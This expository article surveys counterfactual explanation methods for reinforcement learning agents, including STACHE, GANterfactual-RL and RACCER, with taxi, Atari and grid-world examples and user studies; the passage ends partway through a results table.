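# Counterfactual explanations of reinforcement learning policies, from single agents to cooperating teams

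## Policies, states and what-if questions

A counterfactual explanation accounts for a decision by describing a similar case in which the decision would have been different. A rejected loan applicant might learn that the bank would have approved the loan if their income had been higher. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns by trial and error how to act, so the decision is an action, such as a taxi turning left or a robot waiting. An observer wants to know why the program chose that action instead of another. Researchers developed most of the methods for answering such questions for a single program. The questions are harder when programs have to work together, as in a group of rescue robots, because the right move for one robot may depend on where the others are.

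### Reinforcement learning

The program that acts is called the agent, and everything it acts on is its environment. At each step the agent observes a state, a description of the current situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that rates what just happened. In a small taxi game that researchers often use, the state consists of the taxi's position on a grid, the passenger's location and the destination. The taxi can drive north, south, east or west, pick up the passenger or drop them off.

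Together these pieces make up a Markov decision process, the tuple $(S, A, P, R, \gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. The transition function $P$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R$ is the reward function. The word "Markov" marks an assumption: the next state depends only on the current state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The agent's aim is to maximise its return, the sum of the rewards still to come,

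$$G_t = \sum_{i=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t-1} r_i ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives on the fourth step from now adds 7.29 to the return.

Training produces a policy $\pi$, a rule for choosing actions. Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, defines a deterministic policy as one that maps each state to one action, $\pi(s) = a$, and a stochastic policy as one that maps each state to probabilities over actions, $\pi(a \mid s)$. Many training methods also estimate $Q(s, a)$, the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy from then on. These estimates are useful for explanation because they also rank the actions the agent did not take.

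For the taxi, a programmer could store the policy as a table with one row per state. That stops working when the state is a camera image or a long list of sensor readings, so most current systems store the policy in a neural network. A person can look up a state's row in a table, but learns very little from reading a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) built a tiny network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. Even this network had 941 weights, and they judged its internal state hard to convey to anyone.

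Working out how a neural policy operates from its internals is possible, but it takes a research project. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. To show that the agent plans ahead, they probed the network's internal activity for concepts that a planner would need, traced how plans formed there, and then altered the activity to check that the agent's behaviour changed with it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reverse-engineers much of the planning mechanism in the same kind of agent, analysing one trained network closely and replicating the results on four more. A passenger who wonders about a detour can't wait for such research. Counterfactual explanation avoids it by examining only how the network's output depends on its input.

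### The idea before reinforcement learning

Wachter and her co-authors were writing about supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples to map an input to an output. They were responding to the dispute over whether the European Union's data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. They argued that an explanation can be useful without conveying how the model works. In their example, an applicant who earns £30,000 is refused a loan but would have got it with an income of £45,000. The general form of such an explanation is that the model returned score $p$ because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned $p'$ if those variables had had other specified values and all else had stayed the same. Ideally, the explanation changes the values as little as possible.

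Finding one is an optimisation problem. Let $f$ be the trained model, $x$ the original input and $y'$ the output that the person wanted. The search looks for an input $x'$ that minimises

$$\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x').$$

The first term pulls the model's output towards $y'$, and the second keeps $x'$ close to $x$. The procedure raises $\lambda$ step by step until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance $d$, Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the absolute changes in all the features, each divided by a measure of how much that feature varies across the data. A change in a highly variable feature then adds less to the distance, and minimising the sum tends to change only a few features.

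The counterfactuals depend heavily on how distance is measured. With a plain squared distance, the search on the law-school data returned counterfactual students whose race was 0.3 or −0.4, although the variable could only be 0 or 1. The nearest input that flips the output may therefore be one that could not exist. Wachter and colleagues note that counterfactuals resemble adversarial examples, which are images that differ imperceptibly from a real photograph but get a different label from the model. They also caution that when a counterfactual leaves a feature unchanged, this is not evidence that the feature played no part in the decision.

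### What changes when decisions come in sequence

The definition carries over to reinforcement learning when "state" replaces "input" and "action" replaces "output". A counterfactual state is an alternative state, usually close to the real one, in which the policy chooses a different action. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, think this translation leaves out too much.

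Time is the main thing that the supervised-learning approach to counterfactuals leaves out. Two loan applications are independent of each other, whereas an agent is in a state because of its earlier actions, and its present action affects the states that follow. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate the problem with chess, using a method from supervised learning to find a position in which moving the piece on c4 to c8 would be the best move. The method returned a position that looked very much like the original but could not be reached from it by any sequence of legal moves. It had judged closeness by features, and chess positions with similar features can easily be far apart in play. The reason for an action may also lie outside the present moment. In one of their grid examples, the agent goes right because it picked up a blue key some steps earlier and now needs the blue lock.

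The same action in the same state can also have different results, so a route to a better state may work once and fail the next time. Supervised methods treat the training data as a sample of realistic inputs, but a reinforcement learning agent has no such data set. One can collect states by running the policy, but this gives only the states that the policy tends to visit.

Gajcin and Dusparic therefore widen both halves of the definition. A counterfactual may vary the features of the state, the agent's goal, its preference among competing objectives, an outside event, or the social and legal expectations on it. The resulting change may be to a single action, a plan or a whole policy, which makes fifteen combinations. One of their examples is a self-driving taxi that takes a long way round with a passenger on board. It is on its way to collect somebody else, and would have taken the direct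 route if its goal had been to deliver its current passenger first. No change to the road would explain the detour. They also separate counterfactual statements, which look back ("had you done this"), from prefactual ones, which look ahead ("if you do this next"). For a loan model the difference is only one of wording, but for an agent it determines whether to search its past or its possible futures.

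When they wrote, most of the fifteen combinations had no methods. The methods they found changed state features to flip one action, as in supervised learning. Saulières, whose survey covers more than 250 papers, repeats their judgement that explainable reinforcement learning has few counterfactual methods. Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, still describe applications so far as limited to simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

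### Three questions that sound alike

"Why this action and not another?" is ambiguous, and methods that claim to answer it often answer different questions.

A counterfactual explanation can show a state in which the agent would have acted differently. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from Space Invaders, the arcade game in which a gun at the bottom of the screen fires at descending aliens. In the real state, the agent moves left and shoots. If one alien is removed, the agent moves right, so a user can infer that this alien mattered to the choice.

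*Why would the user's plan fail?* Writers on explanation call the user's alternative the foil and what actually happened the fact. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent has to reach a key and a skull stands in the way. The agent plans to jump over the skull, and the user proposes walking left instead. The explanation is a missing precondition, a condition that must hold in a state before an action can work there. In this case, the agent can move left only if there is no skull on the left. A foil can also be possible but have a higher cost than the agent's plan. In a modified version of the game, the user suggests attacking the skull, and the explanation is that an attack next to a skull has a cost of at least 500, while the agent's entire plan has a cost of 20.

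Some counterfactual explanations show what would have happened if the agent had taken another action. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) present COViz, a method they apply to a simulated car on a motorway. COViz makes the car take the action that the agent ranks second, then hands control back to the policy for a few steps. The user sees both futures in the same picture, with a red rectangle marking the car that took the other action. Amitai and colleagues concede that this does not explicitly answer the "why" question, but it lets the user infer what the agent prefers from what the alternative would have led to. *TalkToAgent* (2025) separates what-if questions about a different action at one moment from those about a different manner of behaving, such as driving more conservatively, and those about a different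 control strategy.

The three answers differ in whether they depend on the policy, the environment or both. The answer about the missing alien describes the policy, and would be true even if no game ever reached that screen. The answer about the skull describes the rules of the game, which would defeat the user's plan whoever was playing. The motorway comparison depends on both, because the environment determines what the forced action does and the policy determines how the car carries on afterwards. These answers are easy to confuse. A player who learns that the agent would have gone right without the alien still doesn't know whether going right would have been a mistake with the alien there.

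### What a method needs access to

The least demanding methods only query the policy, giving it a state and reading off the action. *STACHE* (Elashkin and Grumberg, 2025), for example, needs no weights or gradients (the derivatives that training uses to adjust the weights). It does need the state as a list of separate variables, such as the taxi's coordinates, and someone has to choose those variables. It may also query states that no run of the game could reach from the present state.

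Other methods learn from recorded data. Olson and colleagues train an image generator on screens and action probabilities from the agent's play, but they also need access to one of the policy network's internal layers. GANterfactual-RL, a later generator of this type, needs only a data set of the agent's transitions.

Other methods need a simulator, and simulators differ in what they allow. *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning* (2023) distinguishes three levels of access. With online access, a program can restart from an initial state and play forward. Local access also lets it return to any state it has already seen, which most simulators can support by saving checkpoints. Random access lets it pick any state and action and sample what comes next. COViz needs local access because at each step it plays out the alternative, reloads the saved state and continues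 the real run. Querying the policy could not replace this access, since a policy doesn't specify what the environment would do next.

Even resetting a simulator can take some engineering. When Gajcin and colleagues applied four methods to a simulation based on New York's bike-sharing scheme, they had to write a new function to restart it from an arbitrary intermediate state. GANterfactual-RL took about 16 hours to train and then produced each explanation in under a millisecond. The other three methods, which search through the simulator, needed no training but averaged between 35 and 191 seconds per explanation.

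### Three robots on a grid

A small example from Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, shows what changes with a team. One aerial robot and two ground robots move around a grid that contains a victim, an obstacle and a fire. The rules are these:

- Rescuing the victim takes the aerial robot and either one of the ground robots.
- Removing the obstacle takes both ground robots.
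- Any robot can fight the fire, but a wall and the obstacle block the way to it.

A robot detects a task only from a neighbouring cell. In the most probable run of the policy that Boggess and colleagues trained, the aerial robot and ground robot 2 first rescue the victim. Next, the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and then the aerial robot puts out the fire.

Two definitions carry the earlier vocabulary over to teams of $N$ agents:

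- A joint state is the states of all agents taken together, $(x_1, \ldots, x_N)$.
- A joint action is one action for each agent, taken at the same step, $(a_1, \ldots, a_N)$.

A joint policy maps each joint state to probabilities over joint actions, and the number of both grows exponentially with the number of agents.

All three questions still make sense here. Someone may ask why a plan that starts with the fire would fail, and the answer is the obstacle. They may ask what would have happened if ground robot 2 had driven to the obstacle first, which a simulator could show. Or they may ask in which state ground robot 1 would have rescued the victim. Placing that robot beside the victim would not be enough, because the rescue can't succeed while the aerial robot is at the other end of the grid.

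## The nearest state in which an agent acts differently

For a single agent, Elashkin and Grumberg, who developed STACHE, make exact what it means for a counterfactual state to be close to the real one. Take the real state $s_0$, a deterministic policy $\pi$ and a distance $d$ between states. A minimal counterfactual state is any state

$$s^{*} \in \underset{s' \in S:\ \pi(s') \neq \pi(s_0)}{\arg\min}\ d(s', s_0).$$

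The counterfactual is the nearest state in which the policy picks a different action. If several states tie for nearest, each is a counterfactual. If the user asks about a particular alternative action $a'$, called the foil, the state must satisfy $\pi(s') = a'$, and the nearest such state may be further away.

A counterfactual should change as little as possible, because any extra change looks like part of the reason for the decision. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (2020) gives the example of a woman who is refused a loan. Suppose the nearest counterfactual applicant is a woman who gets the loan, and a second applicant, identical except that he is male, also gets it. Gender did not affect the model's decision, but if the rejected woman saw only the second applicant, she would think it did.

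### What counts as near

As in Wachter and colleagues' law-school example, the choice of distance can change the answer. The taxi game shows how. Its documentation, Gymnasium's *Taxi*, describes a five-by-five grid with four landmarks: Red, Green, Yellow and Blue, numbered 0 to 3. It packs each state into a single whole number:

$$((\text{row} \times 5 + \text{column}) \times 5 + \text{passenger}) \times 4 + \text{destination}.$$

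Suppose the taxi and the passenger are both at Red, in the top left corner, and the passenger wants to go to Yellow. This is state 2. The table shows the size of five changes to this state under three distance measures. The first is the difference between the state numbers, and the second is the sum of the differences in the four variables. The third, which STACHE uses, counts any change of passenger location or destination as 1.

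| Change | State number | Sum over variables | STACHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination from Yellow to Blue | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Passenger from Red to Blue | 12 | 3 | 1 |
| Taxi one column right | 20 | 1 | 1 |
| Taxi one row down | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Taxi three rows down | 300 | 3 | 3 |

A search by state number would try every other destination before moving the taxi one cell, so it would tend to attribute the change in action to the destination. The plain sum makes Blue three times as far from Red as Green is, only because of how the landmarks are numbered. STACHE's distance avoids both problems but doesn't account for walls. Near the top of the map, two cells on either side of a wall are at distance 1, although the taxi needs five moves to get between them.

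The distance between states also depends on how they are split into variables. Elashkin and Grumberg point out that two ways of splitting the same state can therefore give different neighbours. Researchers use other distance measures too, and *Rethinking Distance Metrics for Counterfactual Explainability* (2024) lists Euclidean distance, scaled absolute differences and edit distances among the common ones. A counterfactual is minimal only relative to the chosen variables and distance measure, which a user can't identify from the result alone.

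### Searching outwards with STACHE

STACHE, published in December 2025, finds minimal counterfactuals exactly, for policies whose states are short lists of discrete variables. It works as follows.

1. The user lists the variables and marks each as numerical (such as the taxi's row) or categorical (such as the destination, where the order means nothing).
2. The distance between two states adds the absolute differences in the numerical variables, $N$, to the number of categorical variables, $C$, that differ:

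$$d(s, s') = \sum_{j \in N} |x_j - x'_j| + \sum_{j \in C} \mathbb{1}[x_j \neq x'_j].$$

3. Any two states at distance 1 become neighbours, which turns the state space into a graph.
4. Starting from $s_0$, the program queries the policy in each neighbouring state, then in the neighbours' neighbours, and so on outwards. This is a breadth-first search. Where the action is the same as in $s_0$, the program continues to that state's neighbours. Where the action differs, it records a counterfactual and does not search beyond it.
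5. From the recorded counterfactuals, it keeps the ones closest to $s_0$.

The search can't miss a nearer counterfactual. By definition, the policy chooses the same action in $s_0$ and in every state closer to $s_0$ than the nearest counterfactual, so the search passes through all of these states before reaching it. The program queries the real policy each time, so its answers involve no approximation of the policy.

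The second half of the explanation is what Elashkin and Grumberg call the robustness region. It contains every state reachable from $s_0$ through a series of single changes, with the action staying the same at every step. Together with the counterfactuals, the region shows which changes to $s_0$ would alter the agent's action and which would not.

Elashkin and Grumberg used both to follow a taxi policy through training. In the state from the table, with the taxi beside its passenger, the untrained network drives north into the wall. The region for that action has 9 states with no evident pattern. Halfway through training and at the end, the policy picks up the passenger, and the region has 3 states that differ only in the destination. This makes sense because the destination doesn't affect whether the taxi can pick up the passenger. Moving the taxi one row or the passenger to Green changes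 the action to driving. Because the policy's action in the original state changed during training, the fall from 9 states to 3 compares the regions of two different actions and doesn't show that either action's region shrank.

In the second state studied, the region grew instead. The taxi is next to Red in the top row, and the passenger is waiting at Yellow and wants to go to Green. Halfway through training, the policy sends the taxi north, away from the passenger, and the region contains only this one state, so any change to it alters the action. By the end of training, the policy sends the taxi south, and the region has grown to 125 of the game's 500 states.

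Elashkin and Grumberg conclude that training narrows the regions of actions that need precision and widens those of ordinary driving. The numbers are consistent with this, but interpreting them requires knowing beforehand which actions need precision. They interpret a region of size 3 as mastery for the pickup and a region of size 1 as confusion for driving, so size alone doesn't measure the quality of a policy.

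The same difficulty arises in MiniGrid, a family of small grid worlds, where Elashkin and Grumberg examined an agent that has to reach a goal in an empty room. In one state the agent moves forward, and the region has 16 states. The nearest counterfactuals shift the agent one cell sideways, after which it turns to realign itself with the goal. In another state the agent also moves forward, but the region has only 2 states, and shifting the agent up one cell makes it turn right. They call the second decision brittle. It may be, but STACHE doesn't simulate what happens next, so it can't show whether the different action would have left the agent worse off.

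The exact search visits every state in the region, so it is slow when the region is large. A shortened version stops once it has checked all states at the distance of the first counterfactual. This helps when that distance is very small. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are only 20 states at distance 1, but if the action first changes at distance 5, the shortened search checks up to 21,700 states. A team's joint state has even more variables. Elashkin and Grumberg also warn that using raw pixels as the variables would make the explanations harder to interpret.

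### Redrawing the screen

Many agents observe only pixels. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) explain why searching directly for the nearest state fails for these agents. The nearest image that changes a network's output is an adversarial example, and the change is usually faint noise. Restricting the search to fewer changed pixels doesn't help. They cite experiments in which changing one pixel was enough, for most images, to make a network assign some wrong label, yet a person learns nothing from such a change. Browne and Swift attribute the problem to the pixels' lack of meaning rather than to the distance measure, since the redness of one pixel doesn't mean anything to a person in the way that income does to a loan applicant.

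The first researchers to explain game-playing agents this way therefore trained networks to redraw the whole screen. Olson and colleagues, who had an early version in 2019, begin by splitting the agent's network in two. The first part, $A$, turns a screen $s$ into 256 numbers, $z = A(s)$. The second turns $z$ into a probability for each action. They then train several further networks on up to 25 million steps of recorded play:

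- An encoder compresses the screen into 16 numbers. A second network, the discriminator, learns to predict the agent's action probabilities from these numbers, while the encoder learns to make that prediction fail. The 16 numbers end up holding the parts of the scene that have little to do with the action.
- A generator redraws the screen from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. Since the encoder has removed whatever hints at the action, the generator has to get that part of the picture from the probabilities.
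- A Wasserstein autoencoder, a pair of networks $E_w$ and $D_w$, compresses $z$ into 128 numbers, $z_w$, and expands them again. It arranges this compressed space, the latent space, so that small movements through it still correspond to realistic activity in the agent's network.

To make a counterfactual for the action $a'$, the program moves through the latent space in small steps, starting from the point for the real screen, to find

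$$z_w^{*} = \underset{z_w}{\arg\min}\ \lVert z_w - E_w(A(s)) \rVert_2^2 + \log\bigl(1 - \pi(D_w(z_w), a')\bigr).$$

The first term measures closeness and the second favours $a'$, much as in Wachter and colleagues' formula, but here two screens are close if they produce similar activity inside the agent. The program converts $z_w^{*}$ back into action probabilities and passes them, with the original 16 numbers, to the generator, which draws the counterfactual screen.

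Olson and colleagues first tested whether the counterfactual images looked real. Thirty people without expertise in machine learning played Space Invaders for five minutes and then rated 30 images from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). Real images averaged 4.97, counterfactual images 4.00, and images from a simplified generator 1.93. The difference between real and counterfactual images was not statistically significant, but with only thirty raters, this is weak evidence that people can't tell them apart.

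In their second study, Olson and colleagues asked 60 people to work out which of two agents was defective. The defective agent could not see its own ship because the researchers had masked that part of the screen, but it scored about as well as the normal agent. Participants watched a video of each agent and guessed, then studied ten screens per agent with explanations that highlighted the changes, and guessed again. Half of them saw generated counterfactuals, while the other half saw the closest matching frame with a different action, taken from 25 million frames of real play.

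With generated screens, the number of participants who identified the defective agent rose from 17 of 30 to 27, and 60% also named the defect, which none of them had managed from the videos. With real frames, the number fell from 19 of 30 to 14, a change that could be due to chance, and 17% named the defect, against 12.5% expected from guessing. The real frames were often very different from the screen they were meant to explain, and some had many more aliens or came from just after the game had restarted. The comparison is imperfect because the program chose the alternative action by a different rule in each group. Participants also relied heavily on the highlights, so the improvement wasn't due to the counterfactual screens alone.

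In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) fed screens generated by Olson and colleagues' method back to the agents and found that only 17% to 28% of them produced the intended action. Most of the pictures that helped people find the defect were therefore probably not counterfactual states. Huber and colleagues suggest that the pictures helped anyway because the generator leaves unchanged whatever the agent ignores, so a ship that never moves from picture to picture reveals the defect.

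### Translating between actions

Huber and colleagues replaced this method with a simpler one from image translation, where networks learn to turn a horse in a photograph into a zebra without changing the background. They sort recorded states into one domain per action, so that the domain of action $a_i$ contains every recorded state in which the agent chooses $a_i$. To explain why Pac-Man went left and not right, they translate the screen from the "left" domain into the "right" domain.

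They adapt StarGAN, an existing translation network that can handle many domains. Its generator $G$ takes a state and a target action, and training penalises it on three counts. One penalty applies when a discriminator can tell the generated screen from a real one. Another applies when a classifier, which has learned to guess the agent's action from a screen, does not assign the target action to it. The last is

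$$L_{rec} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl\lVert s - G(G(s, a'), a) \bigr\rVert_1 ,$$

which translates the screen to the new action and back again, and measures how much of the original has gone missing. A generator that redrew the maze without need would have trouble restoring it.

An agent plays some actions far more than others and often revisits the same states, so Huber and colleagues removed duplicates from the training data and evened out the actions. Without this cleaning, the share of generated states that produced the intended action fell from 59% to 45% for one agent. Across five agents, with the data prepared somewhat differently for Space Invaders, the share ranged from 46% to 70%. That is two to four times better than the older method, but many of the explanations are still false. The classifier stands in for the agent during training, and it can match a screen to the intended action when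 the agent would act differently. The agents read the last four frames to detect movement, but Huber and colleagues tested them on four copies of the generated frame, so nothing in the scene moved.

In their user study, people on Amazon Mechanical Turk tried to identify the strategies of three Pac-Man agents trained for different rewards: one for the game's normal score, in which catching blue ghosts earns the most points, one for eating power pills, and one for staying alive. Participants saw five screens per agent and named the objects that mattered most to it, scoring up to one point per agent. The 30 people who saw no counterfactuals averaged 0.8 points out of three. The 28 who saw counterfactuals from the older method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw those from the new method averaged 1.65, significantly more than either of the other groups.

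Despite the better scores, the groups did equally well at choosing which agent should play on their behalf, either to score points or to survive. People who saw counterfactuals were no more satisfied than those who saw none, and those who saw the older method's counterfactuals were significantly less satisfied. Some complained about visual glitches. Huber and colleagues suggest that choosing an agent also takes knowledge of the game, because many people assume that the agent that survives longest will score most, although in Pac-Man an aggressive agent can score more.

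### Working backwards from the wanted result

A more recent approach starts from what the user wanted to happen. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) designed explanations for people who can't retrain an agent but can rearrange its surroundings. In their opening example, a user doesn't realise that the colour of a pallet matters to a robot. A picture of the pallet in the right colour would show the user what to change.

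Their agent, built on DreamerV3, learns a world model, which is a network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Given the action the user wanted, the world model predicts the state that would have followed. Singh and colleagues add a reverse world model, which takes that predicted state and the wanted action and generates a state that could have come before. They train it on the agent's recorded experience, with the order of time reversed and the rewards removed.

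The generated state is supposed to show what the world should have been like for the agent to prefer the wanted action. Whether it does is less certain than it sounds. By Bayes' rule, a reverse model learns

$$\Pr(s_t \mid s_{t+1}, a_t) \propto \rho(s_t)\,\mu(a_t \mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

where $\rho(s_t)$ is how often the state occurs in the recorded experience and $\mu(a_t \mid s_t)$ is how often the agent took the action there. The factor $\mu$ does favour states in which the agent tended to take that action. But the recordings include the choices of earlier, half-trained versions of the policy, and nothing requires the final policy to choose the action in the generated state. Singh and colleagues report no test of whether it does. Nor does the method look for the nearest such state, so the result need not be a minimal counterfactual.

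Generated pictures of what the agent expected helped people find faults. Seventy people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee from odd ingredients, such as lava, because somebody had moved, blocked or removed an object. They had to identify the object and what had happened to it, with a 1 in 16 chance of guessing right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw a generated picture with each snapshot. This group was right 64.86% of the time, compared with 26.52% for the others. They took no longer, and reported less mental effort and more trust. The hardest fault to identify was the removal of an object that the recipe didn't need, which 27% got right with the pictures and 3% without.

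The set-up suited the method, though, because Singh and colleagues had deliberately trained each agent in one unchanging kitchen so that any alteration would disrupt its behaviour. A reverse model trained only on the original kitchen will tend to draw that kitchen, which participants could compare with the altered one. If an agent were trained in many kitchens, there would be no single expected layout to draw, and its reverse model might be much less helpful.

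### States that could never occur

None of these definitions requires the counterfactual state to be possible. According to Gymnasium, 96 of the taxi game's 500 states never arise, because they put the passenger at the destination while the taxi is somewhere else. Two of the ten neighbours that STACHE checks for the navigation state above are impossible for this reason. One moves the passenger to Green, their destination, and the other changes the destination to Yellow, where the passenger is waiting.

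One of the counterfactuals for the pickup state may even be such a case. The state's region covers three of the four destinations, so switching to the fourth must change the action. The fourth is probably Red, where the passenger is standing. The passenger and the destination are both at Red only after a successful trip, when the episode is over and the agent has no more actions to choose.

Generated screens can contain worse errors. For the submarine game Seaquest, Olson and colleagues show a counterfactual with the player's submarine in two places at once. Saulières reproduces a Ms Pac-Man screen in which the agent supposedly moves left, but Ms Pac-Man is missing from the screen. On the bike-sharing task, Gajcin and colleagues found that 82% of GANterfactual-RL's states obeyed the rules, compared with 100% for methods that search through the simulator.

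Besides looking unrealistic, an impossible state is one where a policy may not act sensibly, because training never required it to act there. *Explore-Go* (2024) describes how a policy that learns only from the states along its best routes can come to rely on accidental cues, such as a background colour, and then fail in states with a different one. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that a small change can be enough to cause failure. It tested an agent on Amidar, a game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid by walking along them. When the agent started with one line already filled, which never happens in normal play and leaves less work to do, its reward fell by a factor of about ten. In wider tests with lines already filled or the player in an unfamiliar place, agents mostly stood still. These positions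 were playable, since agents trained on them scored 77% and 90% of the normal reward.

If a policy acts consistently in the states it was trained on but erratically just outside them, a search for the nearest counterfactual will often return one of the erratic states. That counterfactual reflects how the network happens to extrapolate, so it doesn't give the user a reason for the agent's action.

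Elashkin and Grumberg defend such states as a way to probe the policy's logic in situations that ordinary play may never reach. They are right when the goal is to test the agent, because the policy does choose that action there, and the choice can expose a dependence that normal play would hide. Witty and colleagues used unreachable states for this purpose. One filled line stopped their agent in Amidar, which would not have happened if it had understood the game. The Space Invaders result also supports using such states, since slightly unrealistic images close to the real screen helped people more than genuine images that differed more from it.

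Whether a state is impossible can also be less clear than it seems. Wachter and colleagues had dismissed adversarial images as not belonging to any possible world. Browne and Swift reply that such images still fool networks after being printed and photographed, so a person could plant one in the real world. Their argument applies to a doctored road sign, but hardly to a state in which a taxi passenger has arrived before setting off.

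An impossible state can therefore be useful to a developer looking for faults, provided the explanation marks it as impossible. It does not help a passenger who asks why the taxi turned south. An answer about a passenger who is already at their destination describes the network correctly, but it does not describe a situation in which the taxi could have turned another way. The passenger needs a state that the game can produce. A search can guarantee this by following the agent's possible moves instead of editing variables one at a time.

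## Alternative states an agent could actually reach

A search that follows the agent's moves measures distance in actions instead of features, and the two measures can differ greatly, as they did for the unreachable chess position. Gajcin's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a farmer who asks an AI system why it predicts a low yield for their tomatoes. One answer is that beans would have yielded more. This changes only one feature, the crop, but the farmer chose the crop at the start of the season, so reaching that alternative would mean going back many actions. Another answer is that more water yesterday would have raised the yield. This alternative is much nearer because it changes only one recent action.

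Measuring distance by features can also make a state seem farther away than it is. Weather and traffic change regardless of what the agent does, so a state two actions away may differ from the present one in many features that do not affect the agent's choice. A feature-based search would overlook that state.

Counting the actions needed to reach a state is also not enough when their results are uncertain. A rejected loan applicant who needs more disposable income could get it in one action by buying a lottery ticket, but as Gajcin points out, the applicant would probably have to buy many tickets.

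### Scoring the route

RACCER (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2024) is a search method built around these points. It looks for a sequence of actions $A = (a_1, \ldots, a_k)$ that leads from the real state $x$ to a state $x'$ in which the policy chooses the foil $a'$. It scores the sequence on three measures, and lower is better on each.

Reachability is the number of actions in the sequence:

$$R(x, A) = \mathrm{len}(A).$$

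Fidelity measures how likely the agent would be to take that route itself. If $x_i$ is the state in which the agent takes action $a_i$, then

$$F(x, A) = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{e^{Q(x_i, a_i)}}{\sum_{b} e^{Q(x_i, b)}},$$

where $b$ runs over all the available actions. Each fraction, known as a softmax, converts the agent's estimates of future reward into something like a probability. Suppose the farmer's system avoids pesticides. A state that it could reach only by spraying the field would get a poor fidelity score, because it says little about how this system behaves.

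The product in this formula shrinks with every extra action, so a long route is penalized on fidelity as well as on reachability. Three actions with a probability of 0.6 each have a product of 0.22, which gives a score of 0.78. The thesis replaces the product with an average. The score also depends on the scale of the rewards. If two actions have estimates of 10 and 9, the better one gets a probability of 0.73. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises this to more than 0.999, although the agent's choices stay the same.

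The third measure is stochastic uncertainty, the probability that the route fails to produce the wanted action:

$$S(x, A, a') = 1 - \Pr\bigl[\pi(x') = a' \mid x' = A(x)\bigr].$$

Here $A(x)$ is the state reached by carrying out the sequence. This state may vary between attempts. RACCER estimates the probability by replaying the sequence ten times in a simulator. If, in eight of the ten replays, the policy chooses $a'$ at the end, the score is 0.2.

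RACCER scales reachability to lie between 0 and 1 and combines the three scores into one loss,

$$L = w_R R + w_F F + w_S S.$$

The three weights, $w_R$, $w_F$ and $w_S$, were equal in the experiments. Validity, the requirement that $\pi(x') = a'$, is not part of the weighted sum, so a short and likely route can't compensate for ending in a state where the policy chooses a different action.

### Growing a tree of possible futures

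RACCER looks for the best sequence with a heuristic tree search, in which each node is a state and each branch an action.

1. The tree starts with the real state as its only node.
2. In each round, the program walks down from the top until it reaches a state that it has not yet explored. At every state $n$ on the way, it takes the action

$$a^{*} = \underset{a}{\arg\max} \left\{ V(n, a) + C \sqrt{\frac{\ln N(n)}{N(n, a)}} \right\}.$$

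$V(n, a)$ is the average value of the states that action $a$ has led to, where a low loss counts as a high value. $N(n)$ is the number of visits to $n$, and $N(n, a)$ is how often the program took action $a$ there. The second term favours actions the program has seldom tried, and $C$ sets how strongly.
3. From the unexplored state, the program tries every available action and samples the possible results of each.
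4. It computes the loss for each new state and updates the values on the path back to the top.
5. After 300 rounds, it discards every state in which the policy does not choose $a'$ and returns the remaining state with the lowest loss.

The user can see the route as well as the state. But unlike STACHE, this search isn't guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual, because it may stop before it has explored the branch that contains it. It also takes a lot of computation. With six actions to choose from, 300 rounds add at least 1,800 states, and the program replays the route to each of them ten times. For a team, every combination of the agents' actions would need its own branch.

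### A dragon and a frozen lake

Gajcin and Dusparic tested RACCER on two small games. In Stochastic GridWorld, an agent on a five-by-five grid has to shoot a dragon. It can do this only from the dragon's row or column, with nothing in between. Trees and walls along the middle column block the shot. The agent can chop them down, but they may reappear while it moves. In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross a grid to a goal, and on icy squares a move sometimes leaves it where it was.

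The comparison was with GANterfactual-RL, the image-translation method, which Gajcin and Dusparic adapted to these grids. Besides the three route measures and validity, they used several measures that apply to any counterfactual state:

- Coverage is the share of questions for which a method returns a state at all.
- Plausibility is the share of returned states that obey the rules of the environment.
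- Proximity is one minus the sum of the absolute differences between the features of the two states. Higher is better.
- Sparsity is the share of features that changed. Despite the name, lower is better.

The table shows the results for fully trained agents.

| Measure | GridWorld, RACCER | GridWorld, GANterfactual-RL | Frozen Lake, RACCER | Frozen Lake, GANterfactual-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 75.4% | 100% | 80.75% | 100% |
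| Validity | 100% | 58% | 100% | 46% |
| Plausibility | 100% | 76% | 100% | 100% |
| Proximity | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.90 |
| Sparsity | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.61 |
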